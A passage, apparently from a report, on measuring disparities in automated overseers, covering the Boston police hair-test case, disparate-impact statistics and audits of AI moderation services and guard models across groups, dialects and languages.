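| Posts the platform restores | 160 | 40 |
| Innocent posts that stay down | 840 | 960 |

The platform restores 80% of the appealed posts in both groups, so its reversal rates look fair. If it estimates its errors by counting successful appeals, it will seem to make four times as many mistakes about group A, although group B ends up worse off. Reviewing everything the filter removes a second time would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to appeal.

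People harmed by a miss are in an even weaker position, because an overseer that overlooks abuse doesn't notify the person who was abused. Douek cites a quarterly report from the Oversight Board, the body Facebook set up to hear appeals. Users asked the board to restore their own content 20 times as often as they asked it to remove someone else's. As she says, there is no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up. A platform that responds mainly to appeals will therefore hear far more about false flags than about misses.

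The Digital Services Act narrows this gap by letting people appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. But someone has to see a post to report it. Members of a private group who are planning to harass a colleague have no reason to report one another, and the colleague may not find out until the harassment starts.

Douek also questions whether human reviewers are more accurate than software. A reviewer who misreads a dialect in the same way as the people who labelled the training data will uphold the filter's mistakes. But human review has purposes besides accuracy. A 2024 Verfassungsblog article quotes a list of them by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price, including giving reasons, protecting people's dignity and making someone accountable. These matter a great deal to a worker who has lost a job, even if the reviewer is no more accurate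 than the software.

### When assessing risk means comparing groups

A duty to manage risk can expose patterns that appeals miss, but often only by comparing groups. A very large platform can't tell whether its filter threatens the right to non-discrimination without checking whose content it misjudges. The error figures for each language already provide a rough comparison, but they won't reveal a problem with a dialect, because mistakes about one dialect of English are counted in the total for English.

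The FTC also compared groups, alleging that Rite Aid's false matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. Its order requires any future risk assessment to consider whether the harms fall disproportionately by race, sex, age or disability. California exempts some hiring and admissions software from its opt-out and appeal rule, but only if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

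These laws differ from disparate impact mainly in what happens once an operator finds a disparity. In a disparate impact case, the operator must justify the practice and may still lose if a fairer alternative exists. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company that had completed its assessments, sent its notices and met the act's other requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted that presumption, but the people the disparity disadvantaged would have had no right to sue under the act.

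## How to measure a disparity when few people are flagged

When an overseer flags very few people, the choice of calculation can make a large disparity look trivial or a trivial one look overwhelming. Lawyers and judges in Boston spent years on this problem in a case about a drug test for police officers. The test used no AI, but like many AI overseers, it screened thousands of people and flagged a few, who could lose their jobs.

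### The Boston hair tests

Starting in 1999, the Boston Police Department tested its officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. If a sample tested positive for cocaine, a doctor checked whether a medical procedure could explain the result, and the officer could ask for a "safety-net" test of a second sample. If neither check cleared the officer, the department dismissed them unless they agreed to drug rehabilitation and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days.

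The safety-net test gave less protection than its name suggests. According to the Massachusetts federal district court in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2015), its cutoff fell in 2001 from 2 to 0.2 nanograms per 10 milligrams of hair, so a much fainter trace could confirm the first result.

Ten Black plaintiffs brought the case, which began in 2005. Seven were dismissed officers, and the others were a dismissed cadet, an officer who had accepted rehabilitation and an applicant who had lost a job offer. All of them denied using cocaine. Their experts argued that airborne cocaine powder can settle on the hair of people who don't use the drug, and that Black people's hair tends to hold more of the powder, partly because of melanin and some cosmetic treatments. The department's experts replied that studies had found similar racial differences in urine and blood tests. They added that no Asian American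 officer had tested positive, although most Asian Americans have at least as much melanin in their hair as the plaintiffs.

The two sides in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) agreed on the numbers, which come from the opinion of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The last column shows how far each year's result was from the result expected by chance if both groups faced equal odds.

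| Year | Black officers and cadets, positive/tested | White officers and cadets, positive/tested | Standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1999 | 15/521 | 10/1,491 | 3.43 |
| 2000 | 4/537 | 3/1,467 | 1.35 |
| 2001 | 3/530 | 3/1,404 | 0.81 |
| 2002 | 15/532 | 4/1,375 | 4.41 |
| 2003 | 6/529 | 3/1,260 | 2.01 |
| 2004 | 4/522 | 4/1,260 | 1.92 |
| 2005 | 3/529 | 1/1,289 | 1.43 |
| 2006 | 5/522 | 2/1,289 | 1.95 |
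| All years | 55/4,222 | 30/10,835 | 7.14 |

Over the eight years, 1.30% of the Black officers' tests were positive, compared with 0.28% of the white officers' tests. The difference is only about one percentage point, but the Black officers' rate was 4.7 times as high.

### Why rare flags always pass the four-fifths rule

The department won the first ruling in 2012. Judge George O'Toole focused on the pass rates, which were 97% to 99% for Black officers and 99% to 100% for white officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jones v. City of Boston*. Over all eight years, the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, far above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

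This result was inevitable. Suppose an overseer flags a share *a* of group A and a larger share *b* of group B. It breaches the four-fifths rule if:

(1 − b)/(1 − a) < 0.8

If neither group's flag rate is above 20%, between 80% and 100% of each group goes unflagged, so the ratio of the lower unflagged rate to the higher can't be less than 0.8. An overseer could flag a fifth of one group and nobody in the other and still meet a 0.8 threshold.

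Rearranging the formula gives the flag rate that would breach the rule:

b > 0.2 + 0.8a

Given the white officers' positive rate of 0.28%, more than 20.2% of the Black officers' tests would have had to be positive. That is at least 854 tests, and 55 were positive.

The First Circuit used a similar example when it reversed O'Toole's decision in May 2014. If a police force dismissed 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones, 82% of the Black officers would keep their jobs, so the force would satisfy the rule.

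Comparing flag rates can exaggerate a disparity when few people are flagged. If the force dismissed one Black officer and no white ones, the ratio of the white dismissal rate to the Black rate would be zero, and that one dismissal would breach the four-fifths rule. The court concluded that the rule could not override a proper statistical test when there was plenty of data.

### Testing whether chance explains the gap

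A significance test assumes that both groups face the same odds, then asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The simplest version for two flag rates divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance would produce:

z = (b − a) / √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)]

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of tests in the two groups, and *p* is the share of all the tests that were positive. In Boston, *p* was 85/15,057, or 0.56%, which makes the standard error 0.136 percentage points. The gap was 1.026 points, so *z* is about 7.5. The 5% threshold that most federal courts use corresponds to a *z* of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a *z* at least as large as Boston's less than one time in a billion.

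The court's figure of 7.14 came from the department, and the opinion doesn't explain the method. The department's experts may have used an exact test, which adds up the probabilities of every possible split of the positives that is at least as uneven as the actual one. An exact test comes within 0.03 of the opinion's figure in every year except 2004, where the printed 1.92 is probably a misprint for 0.92. For all eight years together, it gives about 6.9. All these totals are far above 1.96, so the choice of method doesn't change the conclusion.

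The department also objected that the tests weren't independent, since many officers took one every year. The court rejected this because the department had raised it too late and supported it with only a vague footnote. The objection probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the gaps in 1999 and 2002 were significant on their own.

Ruling out chance doesn't identify the cause of the gap. It might have come from false positives or from a higher rate of cocaine use among the Black officers. An auditor would need to compare error rates to tell these apart. The First Circuit held that the officers didn't have to prove the test inaccurate at the first step, because accuracy was relevant to the department's justification.

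### When the sample is huge

Suppose a platform's filter flags 1.00% of ten million posts by group A and 1.03% of ten million posts by group B. The gap is 0.03 percentage points and its standard error is about 0.0045, so the groups differ by about 6.7 standard deviations. That is almost as strong a statistical result as Boston's, although group B's flag rate is only 3% higher than group A's.

This happens because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. With a hundred times as many posts, the same gap is ten times as many standard errors. A platform that tests all its posts will therefore find almost any difference between groups statistically significant.

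The result also depends on treating every post as independent evidence. Many posts by one author use the same words, so a filter that flags one will often flag the rest. In the extreme case, where each author writes 100 posts and the filter treats all of an author's posts alike, the ten million posts from each group count as only 100,000 independent ones. The result then falls from 6.7 standard deviations to 0.67, which chance could easily explain. An auditor can avoid this mistake by calculating the uncertainty from differences between authors.

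Comparing many groups creates false alarms too. At the 5% threshold, about five in every 100 comparisons will look significant even if the filter treats every group identically. A simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of comparisons and use the result as the new threshold.

### When the sample is too small

An outside auditor may be able to test only a few hundred posts. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of group A's innocent posts and 3% of group B's, and the auditor tests 200 innocent posts from each. On average, the filter will flag two of A's and six of B's. The audit has only about a 28% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so it will usually miss this threefold disparity.

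This chance of detecting a real difference is called statistical power. Researchers often aim for 80%, and the number of posts they need from each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

| True flag rates | Posts needed from each group |
|---|---:|
| 1% and 3% | 770 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 1% and 1.03% | 1.75 million |

Misses take even more work to measure, because the auditor has to find violations first. To distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 30% with the same power, an auditor needs about 290 violations from each group. If 2% of posts break a rule, the auditor has to label about 14,500 randomly chosen posts per group to find that many.

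The yearly figures from Boston show that a few flags can prove little. In 2005, the Black officers' positive rate was more than seven times the white officers', but there were only four positive tests and the difference was 1.43 standard deviations. The officers would probably have lost at the first step if the case had covered only that year. The First Circuit compared combining the years to tossing a coin more often, since three tails in four tosses is unremarkable but 30 in 40 is very unlikely.

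A small audit that finds "no significant disparity" may have had little chance of finding one, so an operator that wants a clean result has a reason to keep its audits small.

### Whether the size of the gap should matter

The department argued that courts should also require practical significance, meaning a gap large enough to matter. The First Circuit saw some merit in this, accepting that the 1978 guidelines treat practical significance as relevant, that a tiny gap is unlikely to reveal hidden intent, and that an employer trying to remove such a gap can't be confident that a new practice will do better.

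But the court refused to make it a requirement, mainly because nobody had defined it precisely. Without a definition, judges would have to rely on their impressions and employers couldn't predict the results. The court doubted that any single number could work, because the importance of a gap depends on the harm involved. A small increase in a drug's mild side effects might be acceptable when the same increase in deaths would not be. Dismissing police officers as drug users is more serious than marking them down on one part of a promotion exam.

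The First Circuit also thought other legal requirements would screen out most trivial cases. Proving that a small gap is statistically significant usually takes a large sample, which plaintiffs often can't get. Even if they prove it, the employer may justify the practice, and it is hard to prove that an alternative would shrink a gap that is already small. If the employer has no justification, the court saw no reason to keep the practice merely because it harms few people.

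The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different approach in *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991). It found no disparate impact because the difference, though statistically significant, was "of limited magnitude". Maatman and Riley, who write about workplace lawsuits from the employer's side, point out that the First Circuit also disagreed with the Tenth. They complain that the First Circuit dropped the requirement of practical significance because it couldn't find a way to measure it, and that employers will now face suits over "practically meaningless" disparities. *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* (Stenger, 2015) also argues for practical significance.

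In the Boston case, one group's positive rate was 4.7 times the other's and careers were at stake, so the gap was meaningful. The critics' worry about meaningless gaps applies much better to large platforms. The First Circuit expected a shortage of data to keep small gaps out of court, but a platform has data on millions of posts. If statistical significance were enough, the platform would have to justify almost every difference between groups, as opponents of disparate impact fear.

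An auditor who borrows the standard can avoid this dilemma. A court needs a rule for deciding whether a case can proceed, but the auditor can report the size of a gap and the harm it does, and let the operator or regulator decide whether the gap needs a justification.

### What an audit should report

A single figure can't adequately describe the Boston results, the large platform or the small audit, so the table gives several for each, with the group flagged more often listed first. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, which means the method used to calculate them captures the true gap about 95% of the time.

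| | Boston hair tests | Large platform | Small audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests or posts | 4,222 and 10,835 | 10 million each | 200 each |
| Flag rates | 1.30% and 0.28% | 1.03% and 1.00% | 3% and 1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 1.03 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Interval for the gap | 0.67 to 1.38 | 0.021 to 0.039 | about −1 to 5 |
| Ratio of flag rates | 4.7 | 1.03 | 3 |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
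| Standard deviations | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Extra flags | 43 | 3,000 | 4 |

The extra flags are those the first group would have avoided if the overseer had flagged its members at the second group's rate. If the 4,222 tests in Boston had come back positive at the white officers' rate, there would have been about 12 positives instead of 55.

The interval is more informative than "significant" or "not significant". The small audit's interval includes zero, so there may be no disparity, but it also includes a gap of nearly five points, which would be much worse than Boston's. That auditor needs more data before reassuring anyone. The platform's interval excludes zero and anything as large as 0.04 points, so more data would add little.

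The number of people affected also matters. The platform's gap is tiny as a rate but produces 3,000 extra flags. If each flag hides a post for an hour, the platform could reasonably give priority to other problems. If each one closes an account or sends police to someone's home, 3,000 is a large number. An audit should also count people separately from flags, since the 3,000 flags could affect 3,000 users or only 50.

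The EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines gives auditors another reason not to rely on the four-fifths rule. The agency projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

### How the Boston case ended

The 2014 ruling settled only the first step. The First Circuit took up the second in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) and held that the hair test was a business necessity. The officers agreed that the department needed a drug-free police force, and nobody disputed that the negative results were accurate. Since more than 99% of the results were negative, the court considered the test highly accurate overall, even if some of the positives were wrong.

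Because few officers tested positive, a possible problem again looked small. Suppose 40 of the 85 positives were false and the test missed nobody. It would have been wrong in only 0.3% of all tests, but in 47% of the positives, where an officer's job was at stake. A test that cleared everyone would have been almost as accurate overall, with 45 mistakes instead of 40. Judge Douglas Woodlock, who took over the case in 2014, noted in a footnote to his 2015 ruling that the officers could have measured errors against the 85 positives but hadn't made that argument.

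The Massachusetts Civil Service Commission had already ruled on ten of the dismissals, including those of several plaintiffs, in *Boston Police Department Drug Testing Appeals* (February 2013). It found that a positive hair test was evidence of drug use but not necessarily conclusive, because scientists disagreed about how well the test could distinguish drug use from contamination. Under state law the department needed just cause to dismiss a tenured officer, and a positive test alone wasn't enough. After weighing the other evidence, including the officers' testimony, the commission upheld four dismissals and overturned six.

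The First Circuit saw no conflict between the two decisions. The commission itself thought the test could legitimately be used to narrow down which officers to suspect. An AI overseer's flag may likewise be a good reason for a person to investigate without being a good reason to punish anyone.

At the third step, the officers proposed an alternative that followed this logic. The department would still test everyone's hair, but it would give random urine tests to those who tested positive and discipline only those who also failed a urine test. A urine test detects cocaine use for only about two days, while a hair test detects it for up to 90, so the urine tests would have to continue for several months. The department already used random urine tests for officers returning from rehabilitation, which suggested that it trusted the tests and could afford them. The small number of flags made this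 alternative easier to carry out, because 85 positives over eight years would have meant following up only about 11 people a year.

Woodlock had ruled for the city partly because the officers had no data on how well the combined tests would work. The First Circuit disagreed. If a jury believed that the hair test produced false positives for Black officers and that urine tests would clear them, it could conclude without a new statistical study that the alternative would reduce the disparity. It could also find that the city had refused the alternative, because the officers' expert had proposed it in a 2003 affidavit and the department had not changed its testing. Officers whom the department had punished before the affidavit could not win on this ground.

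In 2007, the department changed its procedure to require stronger confirmation of a positive result. One of its lawyers testified in 2010 that it had recorded only one confirmed positive for cocaine since the change. There had been about 11 a year before, but as Woodlock pointed out, the drop doesn't show how many drug users the new procedure missed.

Woodlock held a six-day trial without a jury in 2018, but the parties settled before he issued a final judgment. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled for a rejected applicant in a separate case, holding that the department could not reasonably reject applicants on the hair test alone, according to Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Court Rules Against Boston Police In Hair Drug Test Case*. The city stopped using the test in 2021. That year it also paid more than $1 million each to two officers, one of them a plaintiff in *Jones*, whose dismissals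 the commission had overturned, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unlawful termination settlements net more than $1M for former Boston police officers*.

In November 2023, the city paid $2.6 million to three other officers and the cadet (GBH, *Boston pays $2.6M to Black police officers who alleged racial bias*, 2023). By 2019 it had spent more than $2.1 million on outside lawyers to defend the test, according to *Victory! Multi-Million Dollar Settlement for Black Police Officers*, a statement from Lawyers for Civil Rights, which represented the plaintiffs.

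## What audits of moderators and safety monitors have found

Platforms seldom publish figures on whose posts they remove, so outside auditors of AI moderators rarely have data comparable to that of the Boston police department, which knew the race of every officer it tested. Most auditors instead run public collections of text through a moderation service that any developer can use, and count what it flags. Some only compare flag rates, while others check the results against labels to find false flags, misses or both.

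### Gaps in flag rates

Achara and Chhabra tested four commercial classifiers: OpenAI's Moderation API, the text moderation services from Google and Clarifai, and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They used online comments that Jigsaw had released with labels for the groups each comment mentions. For each trait, such as sexual orientation, they compared comments about a majority group, such as heterosexual people, with comments about all other groups combined.

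All four classifiers had their largest gaps for sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap was the biggest, with a difference of 13.2 percentage points between its flag rates for the two sets of comments. Its gaps were 7.4 points for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Some gaps were larger when a comment mentioned two traits. For example, the ethnicity gap was 10.4 points among comments that also mentioned gender, so an audit that examines one trait at a time can miss part of the problem.

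These figures show only unequal flag rates. The comments came with toxicity labels, but Achara and Chhabra didn't use them to separate false flags from correct ones, so some of the gap may exist because people write more abuse about gay people than about straight people. They also reported each gap as an absolute value, which doesn't show which group was flagged more.

Google's classifier had the smallest gaps, but it flagged a much larger share of comments than the others did. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed Perspective's gaps and widened Google's.

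### The subject of a text and its author

This audit groups comments by the people they mention, and a comment's author may not belong to that group. For example, a comment about gay people could come from a gay man, his sister or someone who hates gay people.

This weakens the analogy with employment law. Duke Power's tests kept Black workers themselves out of better jobs, and the closest equivalent on a platform is an author whose post is removed. Achara and Chhabra's data can't show whether gay authors have more posts removed than straight authors. If the extra flags are on abusive posts, the filter may even be protecting gay people.

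False flags on comments about gay people probably affect gay authors more than others, because people tend to write about their own lives. LGBTQ creators made this complaint against YouTube. It rests on the assumption that gay people write a disproportionate share of these comments, and a court would want evidence for that.

When a moderator misses an abusive text, the group the text is about is usually the right one to record, because an insult that stays online hurts its target whoever wrote it. An audit that sorts texts by the group they are about is therefore better evidence about protection from abuse than about censorship.

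### False flags across nine identity groups

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) looked only for false flags. They tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Jigsaw, along with Meta's guard model Llama Guard and Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which they prompted to act as a moderator. They gave each system about 544,000 short texts, such as online comments, and about 23,700 longer ones. Most of the longer texts were summaries of films and television episodes, which stood in for the stories people might ask a chatbot to write.

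The labels for the plot summaries came from the films' age ratings. A flag on a summary counted as false if the film was suitable for 13-year-olds. This avoids relying on annotators who may misread a dialect or dislike a group, but it can't measure misses, because the summary of an adult film may be harmless.

They divided each group's false-flag rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The table gives the worst result on the longer texts for the three systems that returned yes-or-no flags. In the first two rows, the last column is the ratio multiplied by the overall rate.

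| System | Overall false-flag rate | Group with the worst ratio | Ratio | That group's false-flag rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 3% | Men | 5.05 | about 15% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 | about 14% |
| Claude | 8% | Men | 2.96 | about 25% |

Men did worst on two of the three, possibly because plots about men contain more fighting. Proebsting and colleagues read a sample of 50 false flags on the longer texts from each system, and found that 29 of OpenAI's and 32 of Claude's involved violence. Such flags might reasonably annoy someone writing a thriller with either system, but they aren't obviously a civil rights problem.

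Proebsting and colleagues found that, after accounting for text length and other features, all five services were more likely to flag harmless texts about non-Christian religions or gave them higher scores. The reasons for false flags also varied by group in ways that match stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful.

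On the short texts, Llama Guard's worst ratio was 2.33, for texts about white people, but its ratio for texts about other races was also high. These ratios compare each group with the whole dataset, and they show that mentioning race at all made a false flag more likely. Comparing the two groups only with each other, as the four-fifths rule does, would hide most of this effect.

Proebsting and colleagues also tested short template phrases that differed only in the group named, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar phrases, and for most groups it made no false flags, or almost none. But it wrongly flagged phrases about LGBT people at 3.59 times the overall rate, and phrases about straight people at 1.83 times. The training seems to have worked for every other group. LGBT people also had the largest gap in Achara and Chhabra's audit.

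Perspective did best overall, with no group's ratio above 1.58 on the short texts or 1.22 on the longer ones, although its ratios compare typical scores instead of flags. Proebsting and colleagues attribute this to Jigsaw's long history of working on the problem. However, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Hate speech that gets through

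Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, measured how often the cloud moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI flagged harmless text and missed hateful text. They used four collections of text, each half hateful and half harmless. On the 50,000 texts in one collection, MegaSpeech, Google flagged 41% of the harmless texts and missed 12% of the hateful ones, while OpenAI flagged 8% and missed 37%.

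Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran a later, larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, which added Perspective and sent the five services about five million queries. The table shows the results for Civil Comments, which consists mainly of open abuse, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on stereotypes and hints.

| Service | Open abuse: false flags | Open abuse: misses | Implicit abuse: false flags | Implicit abuse: misses |
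|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a larger share of the implicit abuse than of the open abuse, and two missed more than half of the implicit abuse. Amazon's good result on open abuse may overstate its classifier's accuracy because, according to the 2024 audit, Amazon may have trained the classifier on those comments.

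Achara and Chhabra drew their comments from the same Jigsaw collection. Google's classifier looked the fairest when they compared flag rates, but in the other audit it wrongly flagged 58% of harmless comments. The two audits set the classifier up differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a filter that flags most comments leaves little room for flag rates to differ between groups.

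The ToxiGen collection had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. By contrast, services often missed abuse of Asian, Latino and disabled people. ToxiGen's texts are partly AI-generated, and Hartmann and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the collection alone.

They also ran a test that doesn't depend on labels. They replaced a minority term in a sentence with the matching majority term, so that "being gay is great" became "being straight is great". If a service scores the two sentences differently, only the swapped word can explain it. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than terms for white people. This is close to the double standard that Heriot and Kirsanow accept as discrimination,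 since the sentences differ only in the group they mention.

Hartmann and colleagues then looked at which words contributed to a service's mistakes, and found that words such as "gay" and "jews" played a part in many of the false flags. Many of the missed texts insulted a group without naming it in the usual way, or included a cheerful word such as "lucky" or "brave". A classifier that relies on group names will flag people who use them innocently and pass abuse that avoids them.

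Some of these apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Two of the researchers read 928 false flags and 1,086 misses by hand. Depending on the service, they thought that 2% to 13% of the "false" flags had correctly caught hate speech, and that 7% to 12% of the "misses" weren't hateful. These labeling errors are too few to account for the main results, but they could easily obscure a small difference between two groups.

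### Dialect

Dialect is better evidence about authors, because people write in it whatever their subject. The early studies examined African American English on Twitter. Sap et al. (2019) found that models trained on annotators' labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. In a separate experiment, annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect, which suggests that relabelling with better instructions could help.

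In the same year, Thomas Davidson and two co-authors trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers generally marked tweets in African American English as abusive more often than tweets in standard English. The researchers had no labels for the tweets they compared, so they could measure the difference in flag rates but not how many flags were false.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) put the same requests in different dialects so that every group would have the same base rate of harmful requests. They started with 4,616 prompts for image generators in standard American English, 2,400 of them harmless, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other dialects while keeping the requested picture the same.

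One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English, and 43.8% in Chicano English, a Mexican American dialect. The rate was only 8.0% in Jamaican English, so an unfamiliar dialect doesn't always raise it. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed and a laptop was classified as safe in standard English but "toxic" in African American English.

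OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction, catching 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. A third filter, LatentGuard, caught 37% of the harmful prompts in standard English and 52% in African American English. Because these prompts were harmful, the higher rate would usually count as fewer misses, although Kim and colleagues call it over-flagging. LatentGuard did over-flag harmless prompts, where its false-flag rate rose from 3.8% to 8.1%.

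When an image filter misses a harmful prompt in dialect, the person who typed it gets the picture they wanted. The people harmed are whoever the picture shows or whoever has to look at it, and they may belong to any group. OpenAI's lower detection rate for Jamaican English is a weakness in the filter, but it doesn't show that Jamaicans get less protection.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the filters were just reacting to unusual spelling. They added random typing errors to the standard prompts until a numerical measure of meaning had shifted about as much as it had for the dialect versions. The filters reacted differently to the typing errors and the dialects. Training a filter on equal numbers of prompts from each dialect largely removed the gap, which makes balanced training a plausible less discriminatory alternative. However, a language model wrote the dialect versions, and real speakers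 may not write "da window" when they ask for a picture. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models.

### Reclaimed slurs

Slurs are hard for filters to judge because the same word can be an attack from a stranger or a greeting between friends. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, split equally between those containing a slur for Black people, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. At least five people from the community concerned had judged each post, and they found that about 59% of the posts used the word in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or friendship.

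The guard model WildGuard flagged every post that reclaimed a slur and nearly every post that used one derogatorily, so an auditor who counted only missed derogatory posts would think it almost perfect. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and the test treated its "harmful request" label as a judgment about the slur, so it may do better in its intended job. The other systems were also unreliable, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 for agreement with the annotators, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur for Black people, almost every system scored below zero.

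OpenAI's moderator often gave high hate or harassment scores to posts that reclaimed slurs, but gave hate scores near zero to many posts that used the slur for women as an insult.

Google's guard model ShieldGemma takes its policy as plain text, so Chance and Chang tried adding a statement that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 points for reclaimed posts, but also by 6 points for derogatory ones. The model became more lenient about slurs in general but no better at telling the two uses apart. An operator who made this change would wrongly flag fewer Black and gay authors, but would probably leave up more abuse of Black and gay readers.

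The audit used only 100 posts for each slur, so an error rate near 50% could be off by about ten points in either direction. Some of the models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are old by the standards of late 2026. Nobody knew who had written the posts. The annotators answered as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, so the false flags are mistakes about what a Black or gay author would have meant.

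### Other languages

Guardrails on language models often work less well outside English, according to the benchmarks reviewed in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). Language isn't itself a protected trait under Title VII, but it often correlates with national origin, which is.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports both errors in early versions of a guard model. A guard trained only on English missed far more harmful requests when they were translated. An attempted fix added translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. The guard then learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers solved this by translating both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages. The paper gives no error rates for these early versions, but it shows how easily fixing missed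 harms can create false flags for the same speakers.

The developers also used a second model to judge whether each translation kept its harmful meaning. In a trial with Amharic, an Ethiopian language, that model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. An auditor who used it to label Amharic posts would have got almost useless labels.

The kind of bias can change with the language. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 language models on pairs of simulated emergency scenarios that differed in a person's race, gender or religious appearance, and collected 19,800 responses in English and Mandarin. Gender made more difference in Mandarin, and race made more difference in English. In both languages, the bias appeared mostly when it was unclear how serious the incident was, and largely disappeared when the call made the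 priority obvious.

An audit that tests only clear threats and friendly greetings may find no disparity in a system that treats groups very differently in doubtful cases. Moderators have the most discretion in doubtful cases, and auditors are least likely to have trustworthy labels for them.

### Systems in use

Facebook has carried out some of the few audits that used real accounts, which are publicly known through press reports. NBC News reported in 2020 that company researchers had studied proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. Unlike most of the tests above, this study compared the people the system would have punished. However, the figure is a ratio of flag rates and doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken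 a rule, and the researchers had to guess each user's race.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that, according to an internal Facebook document, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust towards white people and men, while the company often failed to remove the most derogatory racist posts. The 90% figure describes only the posts that the software caught, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech the software missed. It is still notable because it's hard to believe that nearly all the hate speech on Facebook was about white people and men.

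The evidence on school monitoring software comes mostly from surveys. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 29% of LGBTQ students said that they or someone they knew had been outed because of the software. Counting a program's errors can miss this harm, because a program that alerts a teacher to a student's message about self-harm may have read the message correctly and still reveal that the student is gay. A survey can't establish how often this happens, since many students may be thinking of the same classmate.

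Health systems use a different kind of monitor, which estimates patients' suicide risk so that staff can offer help. Yates Coley and co-authors tested two such models in 2021 on records of nearly 14 million mental health visits. The models predicted deaths by suicide well for white, Hispanic and Asian patients, but worse for Black patients, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and patients with no recorded race. The main danger here is failing to flag a patient at risk, because a flag leads a clinician to call. A group that the model rarely flags therefore loses a benefit, but an auditor who counted every flag as a penalty, as one would for a content filter, would conclude that the group was better off.

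It is harder to tell which group is worse off with school software, because one flagged pupil may be seen by a counsellor and another by the police. An auditor first has to find out what the school does with its alerts.

### Harmed twice by the same filter

The audits suggest that the same filter can wrongly silence gay people and fail to protect them from abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found that services wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing the word "gay" and missed implicit hate against LGBTQ people. The evidence is weaker on authorship, because no one has used a working platform's records to show that gay authors have more innocent posts removed than other authors. But it would be surprising if they didn't, since filters tend to flag words they would use to describe themselves.

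A single flag-rate ratio can miss this completely. Suppose a filter screens 1,000 posts about each of two groups, and 200 in each set are abusive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive posts the filter flags | 160 | 100 |
| Harmless posts the filter flags | 40 | 100 |
| All flags | 200 | 200 |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 12.5% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |

The filter flags 20% of the posts about each group, so the ratio of the two flag rates is exactly 1. But it is two and a half times as likely to flag a harmless post about group B as one about group A, and two and a half times as likely to miss an abusive one. The flag rates are equal because the extra misses for group B offset the extra false flags.

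In the 2025 audit, two real services also had similar flag rates but different error rates. Half of the texts in Civil Comments were toxic, so the error rates imply that Amazon flagged about 50% of all the comments and Microsoft about 46%. But Microsoft made nearly three times as many false flags as Amazon and more than three times as many misses.

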